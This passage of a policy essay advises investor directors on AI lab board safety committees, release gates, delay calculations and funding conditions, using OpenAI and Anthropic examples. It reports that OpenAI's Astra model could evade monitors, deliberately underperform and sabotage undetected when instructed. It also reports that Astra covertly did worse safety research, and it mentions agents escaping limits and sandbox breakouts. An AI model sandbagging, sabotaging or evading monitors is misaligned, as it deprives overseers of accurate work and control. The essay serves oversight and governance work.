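A new committee can avoid this problem if its remit names training runs, internal deployment, dangerous-capability tests and restarts after an incident. It needs the power to approve or reject a few major steps in advance and to stop anything else it considers dangerous. Management may object that part-time directors would be interfering in daily research, but the committee doesn't have to approve every experiment.

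On safety questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission. Not For Private Gain observed in November 2025 that this rule extends to "all actions and decisions" of the safety committee's members. That extension is worth copying because, once the committee takes up a matter, management will find it hard to argue that the matter is purely commercial.

As chair, Kolter is entitled to whatever information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else about safety that goes to them. If management keeps an incident from those directors, this right doesn't entitle him to hear about it. The committee therefore also needs the power to request documents and interview staff directly. OpenAI's committee may be able to do this through the nonprofit, which the memorandum entitles to reasonable access to the company's employees, research and models.

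### What the committee has done with its powers

In his 2025 interview with O'Brien, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. When he had to answer in court in May 2026, he said the committee's requests for data had caused delays. He also said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, and that there had been no pushback.

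Kolter's testimony is probably the best public evidence that a safety committee can change a lab's decisions. He knew the facts and was under oath, though his answer also helped OpenAI, a defendant. But a delay could mean two days for missing paperwork or two months while engineers repair a safeguard. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things management was happy to give.

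A lab could clear up much of this without revealing secrets. Once a year, the committee could publish how many delays it caused, how long each lasted and, in a sentence, what changed. If management won't agree to publication, an investor director can at least ask management to give the list to the full board.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain raised doubts about whether the committee could do its job. All the committee's members were part-time. There was no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified at the trial that the company "ensures safety" and had called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

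The committee may have staff whom OpenAI hasn't mentioned publicly. But if they work for the company, their careers may depend on the managers the committee is meant to check. The nonprofit can solve this under the memorandum, which requires the company to give it the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two can't agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors probably haven't insisted on them.

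They may have had little reason to insist. Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board when the critics wrote, and *Not For Private Gain* counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, who was on the committee when it became independent, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, cites the trial record in saying that he also held shares in Cerebras, a company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. In 2024, OpenAI removed its chief executive from the committee but kept at least one member with a commercial interest.

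That same month, OpenAI met one of the critics' demands when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to both its board and the committee. The agreements had required a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and his appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice describes a simpler condition, that two of the nonprofit's directors must stay off the company's board, and OpenAI clearly meets it.

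Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He presented these figures as personal beliefs, not the output of a model. He thought neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also said that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge labs by results they can verify.

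It would be odd to recruit someone with those views just for show. But Christiano also has a job as a government adviser on AI, so the committee's new expert appears to be part-time. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered the critics' questions about staffing.

### Should the committee advise, approve or object?

An advisory committee has to persuade the full board, possibly after management has announced a launch date. Its advice still has some value, because directors who reject their own committee's written warning will have to explain themselves if something goes wrong.

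A committee that can decide for itself needs either a power to object, where the model is released unless the committee acts, or a right to approve, where the model stays in the lab until the committee agrees. The difference matters most when time is short. Late papers only delay the launch if the committee must approve it, but they help management if the committee can only object, because it may not finish reading before the launch.

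When a committee has an even number of members, its votes can tie, so it matters whether it must vote to approve a model or to stop it. Anthropic's committee had two members in October. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two members has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and voting against it, and that they judge independently. If both must vote to stop the model, they will stop it 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the time. If both must approve it, they will stop it unless both miss the danger, so they will stop it 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%, of the time.

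The approval rule also stops more safe models. If each member wrongly objects to a safe model 20% of the time, a two-member committee will stop it 4% of the time when both must agree to stop it, and 36% of the time when both must agree to approve it. Members who read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gap would be smaller. Still, a lab has good reason to require the committee's approval only for its most dangerous steps and give it a power to object to the rest. OpenAI's memorandum appears to give its committee both powers.

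### Who should sit on the committee?

The chief executive and anyone who reports to them should not sit on the committee. They can present their case and answer questions, but the members should spend part of every meeting without them. Directors whose own companies do a lot of business with the lab should normally stay off the committee too.

At least one member should be able to read an evaluation without help. The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY has a similar rule for large American banks, which must have a board risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The committee must meet at least quarterly. The largest banks must also have a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive. A lab could adopt most of these requirements unchanged.

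An investor director has a reasonable claim to a seat on the committee. They may know the financing contracts better than any other outside director, and so be able to tell when a deadline was set for financial reasons. They may also have more time for the lab than a director who runs another large company. But their fund probably gains from an early release.

Most safety committees are small, and one biased vote does the most damage on a small committee. Assuming, as before, that each impartial member has a 70% chance of voting to stop a dangerous model, a majority of three such members would stop it 78% of the time. If an investor who never votes to stop a model replaces one of them, both of the others have to vote against it, and the chance falls to 49%. On a committee of five, the same change lowers the chance from 84% to 65%. Few investors would be that stubborn, so the drop would usually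 be smaller.

An investor director should usually stay off a committee that can stop a model by its own vote. If the committee only advises, the investor can do less harm, since the full board will vote anyway. The investor's knowledge of the contracts may also be useful. Even then, impartial members should be able to form a majority without the investor. The investor should also stand aside while the fund is preparing to sell its shares.

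The best measure of an investor director's conflict of interest is how much their fund depends on the lab. The usual independence rules can miss this. The American rule for audit committees, for example, generally treats directors as unaffiliated with a company if they are not executives and own 10% or less of its voting shares. A partner in a venture fund could pass that test even if the lab accounted for half the fund's value. Before the board appoints the committee, the director should disclose what percentage of the fund's value the lab represents and any share of the fund's profits they would personally receive.

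A director who stays off the committee can still attend its meetings and ask questions without voting. The board should guarantee this in writing, along with the right to see the committee's papers, including its legal advice. Yasmin Razavi's absence from Anthropic's safety and risk committee looks like the right choice if the committee can stop a model, provided she still gets the same information as its members.

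### Staff, money and lawyers

The committee needs a few full-time staff whom it can hire and dismiss. They would read the raw results, follow up on promised fixes and warn members when management leaves something out of a paper. Two or three people could do this at most labs if internal audit handled the larger investigations. Without staff, a committee would struggle to look into a serious complaint, such as the open letter that three dismissed safety employees addressed to OpenAI's committee (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

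The committee also needs a budget that management can't cut. American law gives the audit committees of listed companies the authority to hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. A board could copy that rule almost word for word into the safety committee's charter. The budget should also cover computing power, so that outside experts can run their own tests on the model instead of only commenting on other people's.

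The committee needs its own lawyer mainly for disputes about its powers. If it tries to stop a training run, the company's general counsel may have to advise both the committee and the chief executive. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the nonprofit's board has its own counsel. Under the California memorandum, outside counsel and the company's chief compliance officer annually train directors who sit on both boards in their separate duties. This training is sensible, but it doesn't give the committee a lawyer to consult in an emergency.

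### What other labs and the EU ask of boards

At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both receive the company's safety reports. The trustees have no money at stake in what they conclude from the reports, but they can't order the company to delay a release. They can press the directors they chose or eventually replace them, but either step may have no effect on a release planned for the following week.

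Anthropic's board committee is closer to the release decision, but there is no public account of it having the power to stop a model. An Anthropic director should ask for a written answer on whether the committee can stop a release or only advise on one.

Most labs promise less in public. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on criteria that included whether they had a board-level risk committee. Nine scored 10% or less on that criterion.

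The scores were based on published documents, not conduct, so a company with an active committee could still score badly if its framework didn't mention the committee. OpenAI, for example, last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so the document doesn't mention the power to halt releases, which the attorneys general secured that October. A framework could also score well by describing a committee that never does anything. Still, the low scores show that most companies had made few public commitments in this area that anyone could hold them to.

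A lab that signs the EU's code of practice must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, normally to a board committee or another suitable independent body. One senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development must support and monitor the work on risk. The lab must provide enough people, money, information and computing power for all this.

If the lab has signed the code, an investor director can use it to argue for a committee with staff, because management has already agreed to the principle. But the code does not require the committee to have a veto, so a purely advisory one could comply. It also does not bind labs that have not signed, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

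### Are these committees window dressing?

There is reason to suspect that having a board safety committee may not make a company safer. Boeing's safety committee met often while the problem with inspection stamps did not improve. OpenAI's committee had unusually strong powers on paper during the months when agents were escaping their limits. Having a committee also makes a company look responsible, which may lead regulators and directors to relax.

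No study has compared AI labs with and without safety committees, and there are too few labs for such a study to show much. Banking has better data because many banks faced the same crisis in 2007 with risk controls of very different strength. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at about seventy large American bank holding companies.

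Much of the index concerned the chief risk officer. A bank scored higher if it had one, if that person was a senior executive among the five best paid, and if their pay was high compared with the chief executive's. The index also measured how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had experience in finance.

Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", measured by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about twelve days. The link with tail risk also held from 1995 to 2010. For that period, the researchers compared each bank's tail risk with its index score from the year before, which makes it less likely that the link only reflects banks tightening their controls after a loss.

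The study can't prove that strong controls prevented losses, because cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and make safer loans. But another study, *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), points the same way. It found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. More conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no significant link to performance or were linked to worse performance.

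In *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries. They found that firms with more institutional shareholders had taken more risk before the crisis and lost more during it. Firms with more independent boards also had worse share returns, apparently because they raised more new capital, which protected creditors at shareholders' expense. This may have benefited everyone except the shareholders, so share prices are a poor measure of whether a board has protected outsiders.

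The main weakness of comparing AI labs to banks is that the losses fall on different people. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, so a good risk officer usually helps them. At a lab, most of the victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders, and a good risk officer may cost shareholders money for years without visibly preventing anything. Banks can also check their risk models against a long record of past losses, while labs have no record of catastrophes, only near misses.

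Despite those limits, the banking studies offer some support for having a senior, well-paid risk officer whom the chief executive can't easily sideline, but little for simply having a committee. If an investor director can win only one concession from management, it should probably be a full-time head of risk who reports to the committee and whom only the committee can dismiss. Another distinguished part-time committee member would be easier to get but would probably achieve less.

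## When should the director vote to delay a release or a training run?

Safety committees usually decide whether to stop a model at a release gate, a decision point that the model may not pass until it meets stated safety conditions. A director should vote to delay if the model has failed a condition, or if a few more weeks of work could find or fix something that would change the decision. Unease alone is a weak reason, because a delay in which nobody learns anything only postpones the risk.

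The board should set the conditions for a delay before anyone has seen the test results. By then the lab will have spent heavily on the model and may have promised it to customers, and almost any result leaves room for argument. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitor three times in 1,000 trials. Without a limit, someone will argue that this is acceptable because the last model did it nine times. If the board has already set a limit of one, management has to ask for an exception and explain why.

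Written conditions also give engineers time. If a team knows in January which safeguards a model with certain hacking skills will need, it can build them by the summer, instead of finding out in launch week and asking the board to accept whatever already exists.

Conditions written early can turn out to be flawed, partly because tests become outdated. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A condition should therefore name the danger as well as the test, so that staff can replace an outdated test without loosening the limit.

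It should also state how sure the lab has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the document is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its managers decide what is sufficient. A condition such as "no attempt to disable the monitor in 3,000 independent trials" is much easier to check. By the earlier arithmetic, meeting it would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000.

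### Where gates stand, and who decides

Requiring approval only at public release is too late for a model that can do damage inside the lab, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A board can require approval at four points.

| Gate | What could go wrong after it | Who decides at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or resuming a large training run | The model escapes or attacks other systems while it trains | Senior research and safety leaders, each with a veto, under guidelines from September 2026 |
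| Internal deployment | The model misuses the access that staff give it | The chief executive or a delegate; Astra also had to pass an alignment test |
| Limited release | A chosen customer leaks access, or the model harms outside systems | The chief executive or a delegate |
| General release | Anyone can try to misuse the model | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board may reverse the decision and the Safety and Security Committee may halt the release |

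OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves most of these decisions to management. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it, because the group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision "where necessary", so a model that leadership approves goes ahead unless the board steps in.

Safety checks on training runs are newer than checks on releases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its long-term aim is a full safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy". OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training.

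Under the guidelines, as described in 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, but the guidelines as reported do not give it a vote.

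This is a good design for a company to apply to itself, and an investor director at another lab could ask for it too. The individual vetoes and compulsory dissent make it harder for a group to talk itself into proceeding. But the people with vetoes are executives whose careers depend on the lab's progress, and OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The board committee should also have a veto over the largest runs.

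OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before staff could use it internally. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making Astra more widely available to its own programmers.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework gave this decision to the chief executive and a designated officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not specify who decides now.

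### How OpenAI's gate held for Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls a model "critical" if it could create a new kind of severe harm. In cybersecurity, this means a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for such a model.

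On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The framework still contained no safeguards for that level.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls, let other work continue, and added monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would be slower until the right safeguards were in place.

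Some of the slowdown had a different cause, the attack on Hugging Face in July. After it, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches. The monitoring still needs that computing power after the pause ends, so a board that approves a run on condition of monitoring should make sure the budget covers it.

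On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was critical. In tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected web browser and had given an ordinary user account full control of an operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later, just under four weeks after its first warning, and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

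Whether OpenAI kept its own rule depends on how one reads the rule. A lenient reader could argue that OpenAI never had to halt, because "cannot rule out" is not the same as "reached" and the company had specified stricter controls by September. But the framework also calls for "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI only forecasts will become critical. And OpenAI wrote the new standard while a finished model was waiting for it, then judged for itself that the model had passed. Writing conditions in advance is supposed to prevent this.

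Still, Astra is probably the best public example of a written threshold slowing a lab down. It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because the lab had just had a serious accident, the Hugging Face attack, and might have tightened its controls anyway.

The evidence for release was mixed. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks with opportunities to cheat by attacking nearby security systems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI argued that these results came mostly from tests in which it had asked for the bad behaviour, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall.

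Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the cheating test related to Astra's training and to add that finding no failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. In November it reported that Astra had been covertly doing worse work on some safety research. It is unclear whether another month of testing would have found this, but a director asked to approve the release on 1 September could reasonably have voted for a short delay because the lab was relying on monitors that the new model was better at evading.

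OpenAI's announcements from 7 August to 1 September do not mention any decision by the Safety and Security Committee, although its chair had testified in May about two earlier delays. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the work to other groups. If so, a director should have asked who was now responsible for running the tests the framework requires.

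### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach when it published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in May. The two documents overlap, but a director needs to know which one management is applying when a release or training run comes up for approval.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its top tier of cyber risk in almost the same words as the critical level in the older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards. The newer document forbids OpenAI to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but allows it to approve continued development and internal use if it finds the risk acceptable. Because the halt on development is only in the older document, it may have no legal force.

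In other respects the newer framework is stricter. It covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also has risk tiers for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework only partly tracks. In the newer framework, OpenAI also says it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. Boards should make that last practice a rule, because otherwise an inconclusive test helps those who want to launch.

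OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and external release. As of early December, though, the Preparedness Framework appears unchanged. An OpenAI director should ask now for a written standard for critical models in biology and AI self-improvement, before one of them comes up for approval.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

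Anthropic originally promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training or hold back the release until the safeguards were strong enough. Promises like this were once common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of three labs, found that all of them had set conditions for halting development and deployment.

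Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, no longer promises a pause regardless of what other developers do. It separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Besides the regular risk reports, the company now commits to publishing a roadmap of safety goals. It also promises to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

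Anthropic argued that if one careful lab stops while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors racing ahead. The company also thought the science of testing models was too immature to draw clear lines, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

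Critics, including Chris Painter of METR, who spoke to *Time*, replied that without fixed stopping points, danger could rise a little with each model and never set off an alarm. The timing is also a problem, because a promise to pause does the most good when a lab has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition gave it more to lose. Its argument about rivals may still be correct, but a director can't enforce much of what is left.

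Based on the new conditions, the director could ask management to state in writing each quarter whether it thinks Anthropic is in the lead and whether it considers the risk of catastrophe significant. The company's policy calls for a delay if both answers are yes, and the board can ask for the evidence behind any no.

In April, two months after the revision, Anthropic still decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a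 weaker model.

Anthropic said that its scaling policy did not require it to restrict the release, which suggests that management can be cautious without a rule. The limited release let defenders benefit while the company worked on safeguards. But because the restriction was voluntary, management could have lifted it as freely as it imposed it. A board that agrees with such a decision should make it binding by resolving that general release needs the directors' approval.

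### Is a four-week delay worth it?

In this invented example, a lab is ready to release a model. Staff think there is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that would do $50 billion of harm, and four more weeks of testing would catch and fix 60% of such flaws. The delay would cost $0.4 billion.

| | Harm to everyone | Harm the company would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if the lab releases now | 2% × $50 billion = $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
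| Harm that four more weeks would avoid | 60% × $1 billion = $0.6 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Result | Delay is better by $0.2 billion | Release is better by $0.34 billion |

The right-hand column assumes that the company would bear a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. On these figures, it would have to bear two thirds for waiting to make financial sense. Management could therefore calculate honestly and still recommend a release that makes the world worse off. The director should ask for both columns, since public benefit law lets directors at Anthropic and OpenAI weigh the harm to everyone.

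Small changes in the probability can reverse the answer. Delay is better only if the chance of a flaw is above about 1.3%, and nobody can reliably tell 1.3% from 2%. The director can still use the calculation instead of falling back on the launch date. If one expert puts the chance at 0.5%, another puts it at 5%, and the director trusts them equally, the average is 2.75%, and the delay would avoid about $0.8 billion of expected harm, twice its cost. When the experts disagree this much, the high estimate affects the average more than the low one.

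The board can also choose a delay shorter than four weeks. If the first two weeks would catch 45% of flaws and the next two only another 15%, the first two would avoid $0.45 billion of harm and the next two $0.15 billion, with each two-week period costing $0.2 billion. The director should then propose a two-week delay followed by a new vote.

The sum is incomplete. The $0.4 billion is the company's loss, which differs from society's. Customers who use a rival's model for a month still get most of the benefit, so part of the company's loss is the rival's gain. But some users lose benefits that revenue doesn't measure. For example, a hospital could have used a model like Astra to find holes in its software.

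The calculation also assumes that all losses are money that somebody could repay. A lab can launch a month late and recover some of the lost sales, but it can't bring back people who died or recall a model that thieves have copied. Irreversible harm therefore deserves extra weight, even if nobody can say exactly how much. And $50 billion is well below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework. If the flaw could do $200 billion of damage, a one-in-300 chance would be enough to justify the same delay.

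Finally, a lab makes this decision many times, so a risk that seems tolerable for one model accumulates. If each release has an independent 2% chance of such a flaw, the chance of at least one in ten releases is about 18%.

### What if a rival releases first?

The best argument against delay is that a less careful rival may take the market. The rival would gain customers, money and influence over future rules, and the public would still face a dangerous model. In the worked example, if criminals would cause a third of the avoided harm anyway by using a rival's model, the benefit of delay falls from $0.6 billion to $0.4 billion and the delay only breaks even. If the rival's growth also adds new risks, release is better.

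The argument that other labs will go ahead anyway is strongest for misuse, because a criminal who can't get hacking help from one lab may well get it from another. It is much weaker when the danger lies in the lab's own model, because a rival's launch doesn't make that model any less likely to escape its controls or sabotage its monitors. When management makes this argument, a director should ask which kind of risk they mean.

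A short delay also gives rivals a fairly small advantage. Astra's delay lasted about four weeks, and OpenAI remained one of the leading labs. But this is weak evidence, and a lab loses more ground in a month when progress is faster. The case for a short delay is strongest when management can name the test it will run or the safeguard it will fix, and give a date for the next vote.

Labs could also delay together. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from OpenAI, supports using both collective action by labs and government measures to help them coordinate. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a later proposal for thresholds that no participating lab would cross without showing adequate safeguards. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to the summary,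 the proposal does not yet set the threshold or explain how to pass the check, so a director can't rely on it for the next vote. Competitors who agree on release dates may break competition law, so the board should take legal advice before management talks to other labs.

A board can act alone by deciding in advance what evidence about rivals would change its decision. OpenAI added a rule of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the change could let the company release a riskier model if a rival had already released a similar one. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, and must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the reduction and stay more protective than the rival.

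Those conditions are a better basis for a decision than an executive's warning during launch week that a competitor is close. But if every lab only has to be a little more careful than the least careful one, the least careful lab effectively sets the standard for all of them, and each can truthfully say that its own actions added little risk. A board should therefore set a minimum standard that stays in place however rivals behave, at least for dangers that come from its own model.

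### A sample board resolution

Some investors may be able to negotiate a contractual veto over dangerous steps, but a majority of the board can vote to set conditions that must be met before the lab takes them. An investor director could propose the following text and work out the figures with the lab's technical staff.

1. **Steps that need approval.** Management will not start or resume a training run above an agreed size, give staff general use of a much more capable model, give outsiders access to it, or release it to the public until the safety committee approves that step in writing.
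2. **Conditions first.** Before testing begins, the committee will approve the dangers to test for, the limit for each one, the number of trials, and the safeguards the model needs. The committee may tighten these conditions at any time. Only the full board may loosen them, and it must publish its reasons to staff.
3. **Doubtful results.** If the tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, we will treat it as having crossed.
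4. **Missing safeguards.** If we have no written safeguards for that level of danger, work to make the model more capable will stop until the committee approves some. Work to test the model or make it safer may continue under the committee's controls.
5. **Time to read.** Directors will receive the full results and any written dissent at least seven days before a decision. If the papers are late or a required test is unfinished, the model waits.
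6. **Costs.** Management will estimate the harm to everyone, not only to the company, and will put revenue figures in a separate paper. Every proposal to delay will state what the lab will do with the time and when we will vote again.
7. **Rivals.** We will consider a rival's model only if the rival has released it and outside tests show that it poses a similar danger. Rumours and forecasts do not count. A rival's conduct is never a reason to accept a model that may escape our control.
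8. **Emergencies.** The chief executive, the head of risk or any member of the committee may pause a run or withdraw a model immediately. Restarting it needs the committee's approval.
9. **Record.** The minutes will show how each director voted and why. Six months later, management will report which of its predictions were wrong.

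## What safety conditions can an investor attach to funding?

A board resolution needs four votes out of seven, and a later majority can repeal it. An investor who hasn't paid yet can ask for many of the same conditions in a contract, which the lab can't change on its own, but can get them only while the lab wants the money.

The lab's lawyers will compare any request with standard terms. Many American venture deals start from free model documents published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body. NVCA's *Model IRA* (2025), its model agreement on investors' rights, includes promises by the company about accounts, insurance, bribery and cybersecurity. None covers catastrophic risk from AI, but an investor can adapt several of them.

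### Six conditions, with sample wording

The simplest condition is one the lab must meet before the deal closes and the investor pays. It suits one-time tasks.

> The Investor need not pay until the board has appointed a safety committee with no executives and every director has received the full current risk report.

Waiting for an outsider's approval before closing is already normal in some deals. JD Supra's list of changes to the NVCA documents includes a closing condition for clearance by CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for national-security risks. But a closing condition applies only until the deal closes, so the lab could disband its new committee a week later.

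An investor who pays in instalments keeps some influence after closing. The later payments fall due only if the company reaches agreed milestones, as Farrell Fritz's *Milestone Money* explains. The model stock purchase agreement now formally includes this option, according to Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025). AMD's staged investment in Anthropic depends on chips, but a milestone could equally be about safety.

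> The Investor will pay the second instalment within ten days after the Reviewer confirms in writing that the evidence supports the risk report's conclusions.

Information rights require the company to send investors regular reports. Under the NVCA model, large investors receive annual accounts within 180 days, quarterly accounts within 45 days, share counts and the budget. They may also visit the company and question its officers, but the company does not have to create new documents and may withhold trade secrets. A lab could classify almost any test result as a trade secret. Investors waive their right as stockholders to inspect company records under section 220, but the waiver does not affect a director's separate right to inspect them.

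The model agreement's optional clause on bribery is a better pattern for safety conditions. It requires the company to answer a large investor's questions about compliance and to promptly report any enforcement action.

> The Company will tell the Investor within two days if it reports a serious safety incident to any regulator, and will give the full report to every director.

The company should send the notice to the investor but give the details only to the directors, because the NVCA terms expressly allow a venture fund to invest in the company's competitors.

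Protective provisions, the investor vetoes over listed actions, usually protect money, but the list has grown before. In 2020 the NVCA added the issuing of cryptocurrencies and other digital tokens, unless the board approved, including its investor directors (Crowell & Moring's *Venture Capital Financing Update*). A safety provision could read:

> The Company will not weaken its safety framework, or reduce the safety committee's powers, without the consent of holders of most of the preferred stock.

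This condition covers changes to the safety system, not individual releases. A veto over releases would be more powerful, but an investor who profits from faster releases would rarely use it, and might give consent in exchange for cheaper shares.

An investor can require the investor director's approval for some decisions. Law Insider's *Matters Requiring Investor Director Approval* gives a typical clause, in which board approval must include a majority of the directors elected by preferred stockholders. The NVCA's October 2025 agreement has no list of such decisions among its covenants. An investor who wants one should limit it to steps that make the lab less safe, so that the director can never block a delay.

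> The Company will not dismiss the head of risk, or cut the safety committee's budget, unless the board approves and the Investor Director votes in favour.

Finally, the lab can promise to keep certain safeguards in place for as long as the agreement lasts. The NVCA model has two rough equivalents. One requires the company to submit a list of governance policies to its board by set dates and review the list every year. The other gives the company 180 days to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to assess and reduce its cybersecurity risks. That phrase would suit catastrophic risk poorly, since a lab could argue that an expensive safeguard was not commercially reasonable.

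> The Company will keep a safety committee with no executives on it. It will also give an evaluator independent of both the Company and the Investor at least three weeks with each new frontier model before release. These promises continue after a public offering and bind every subsidiary.

The last sentence of that sample matters because most of the NVCA promises end immediately before a company goes public. Under the model wording, Anthropic's investors would have lost them in November 2026. *NVCA Updates Model Legal Documents to Address Moelis Ruling* reports advice to put committee requirements in the company's charter. One reason an investor might prefer the charter for vetoes too, according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, is that an action that breaches a protective provision there counts as void from the start. If the promise is only in a contract, the investor may have to ask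 a court for an order or damages after the lab has acted.

### The investor and its director have different duties

An investor may generally use its contract rights, including a veto, in its own interest. But the partner a fund sends to the board has to act for the company, even when the contract says that a decision needs that partner's vote. The NVCA agreement makes this distinction in the clause that lets a fund back competitors, which does not excuse the fund's director from fiduciary duties. A director who stayed in the board's talks with the fund could be both requesting a veto for the fund and advising the board on whether to grant it.

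An investor can lose its freedom to act in its own interest if it uses its rights to take control of a company. In *Basho Technologies v. Georgetown Basho Investors* (2018), a Delaware judge found that an investor had used its veto over new financing to cut a software company off from other funders, and then made it accept harsh terms. The judge held that the investor had become a controller, owed the company fiduciary duties and had breached them. Since a 2025 change in the law, an investor with less than a third of the votes generally does not count as a controller. The case is still a warning to an investor who wants a veto over all of a lab's other funding to enforce a safety condition.

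### How far can a contract bind the board?

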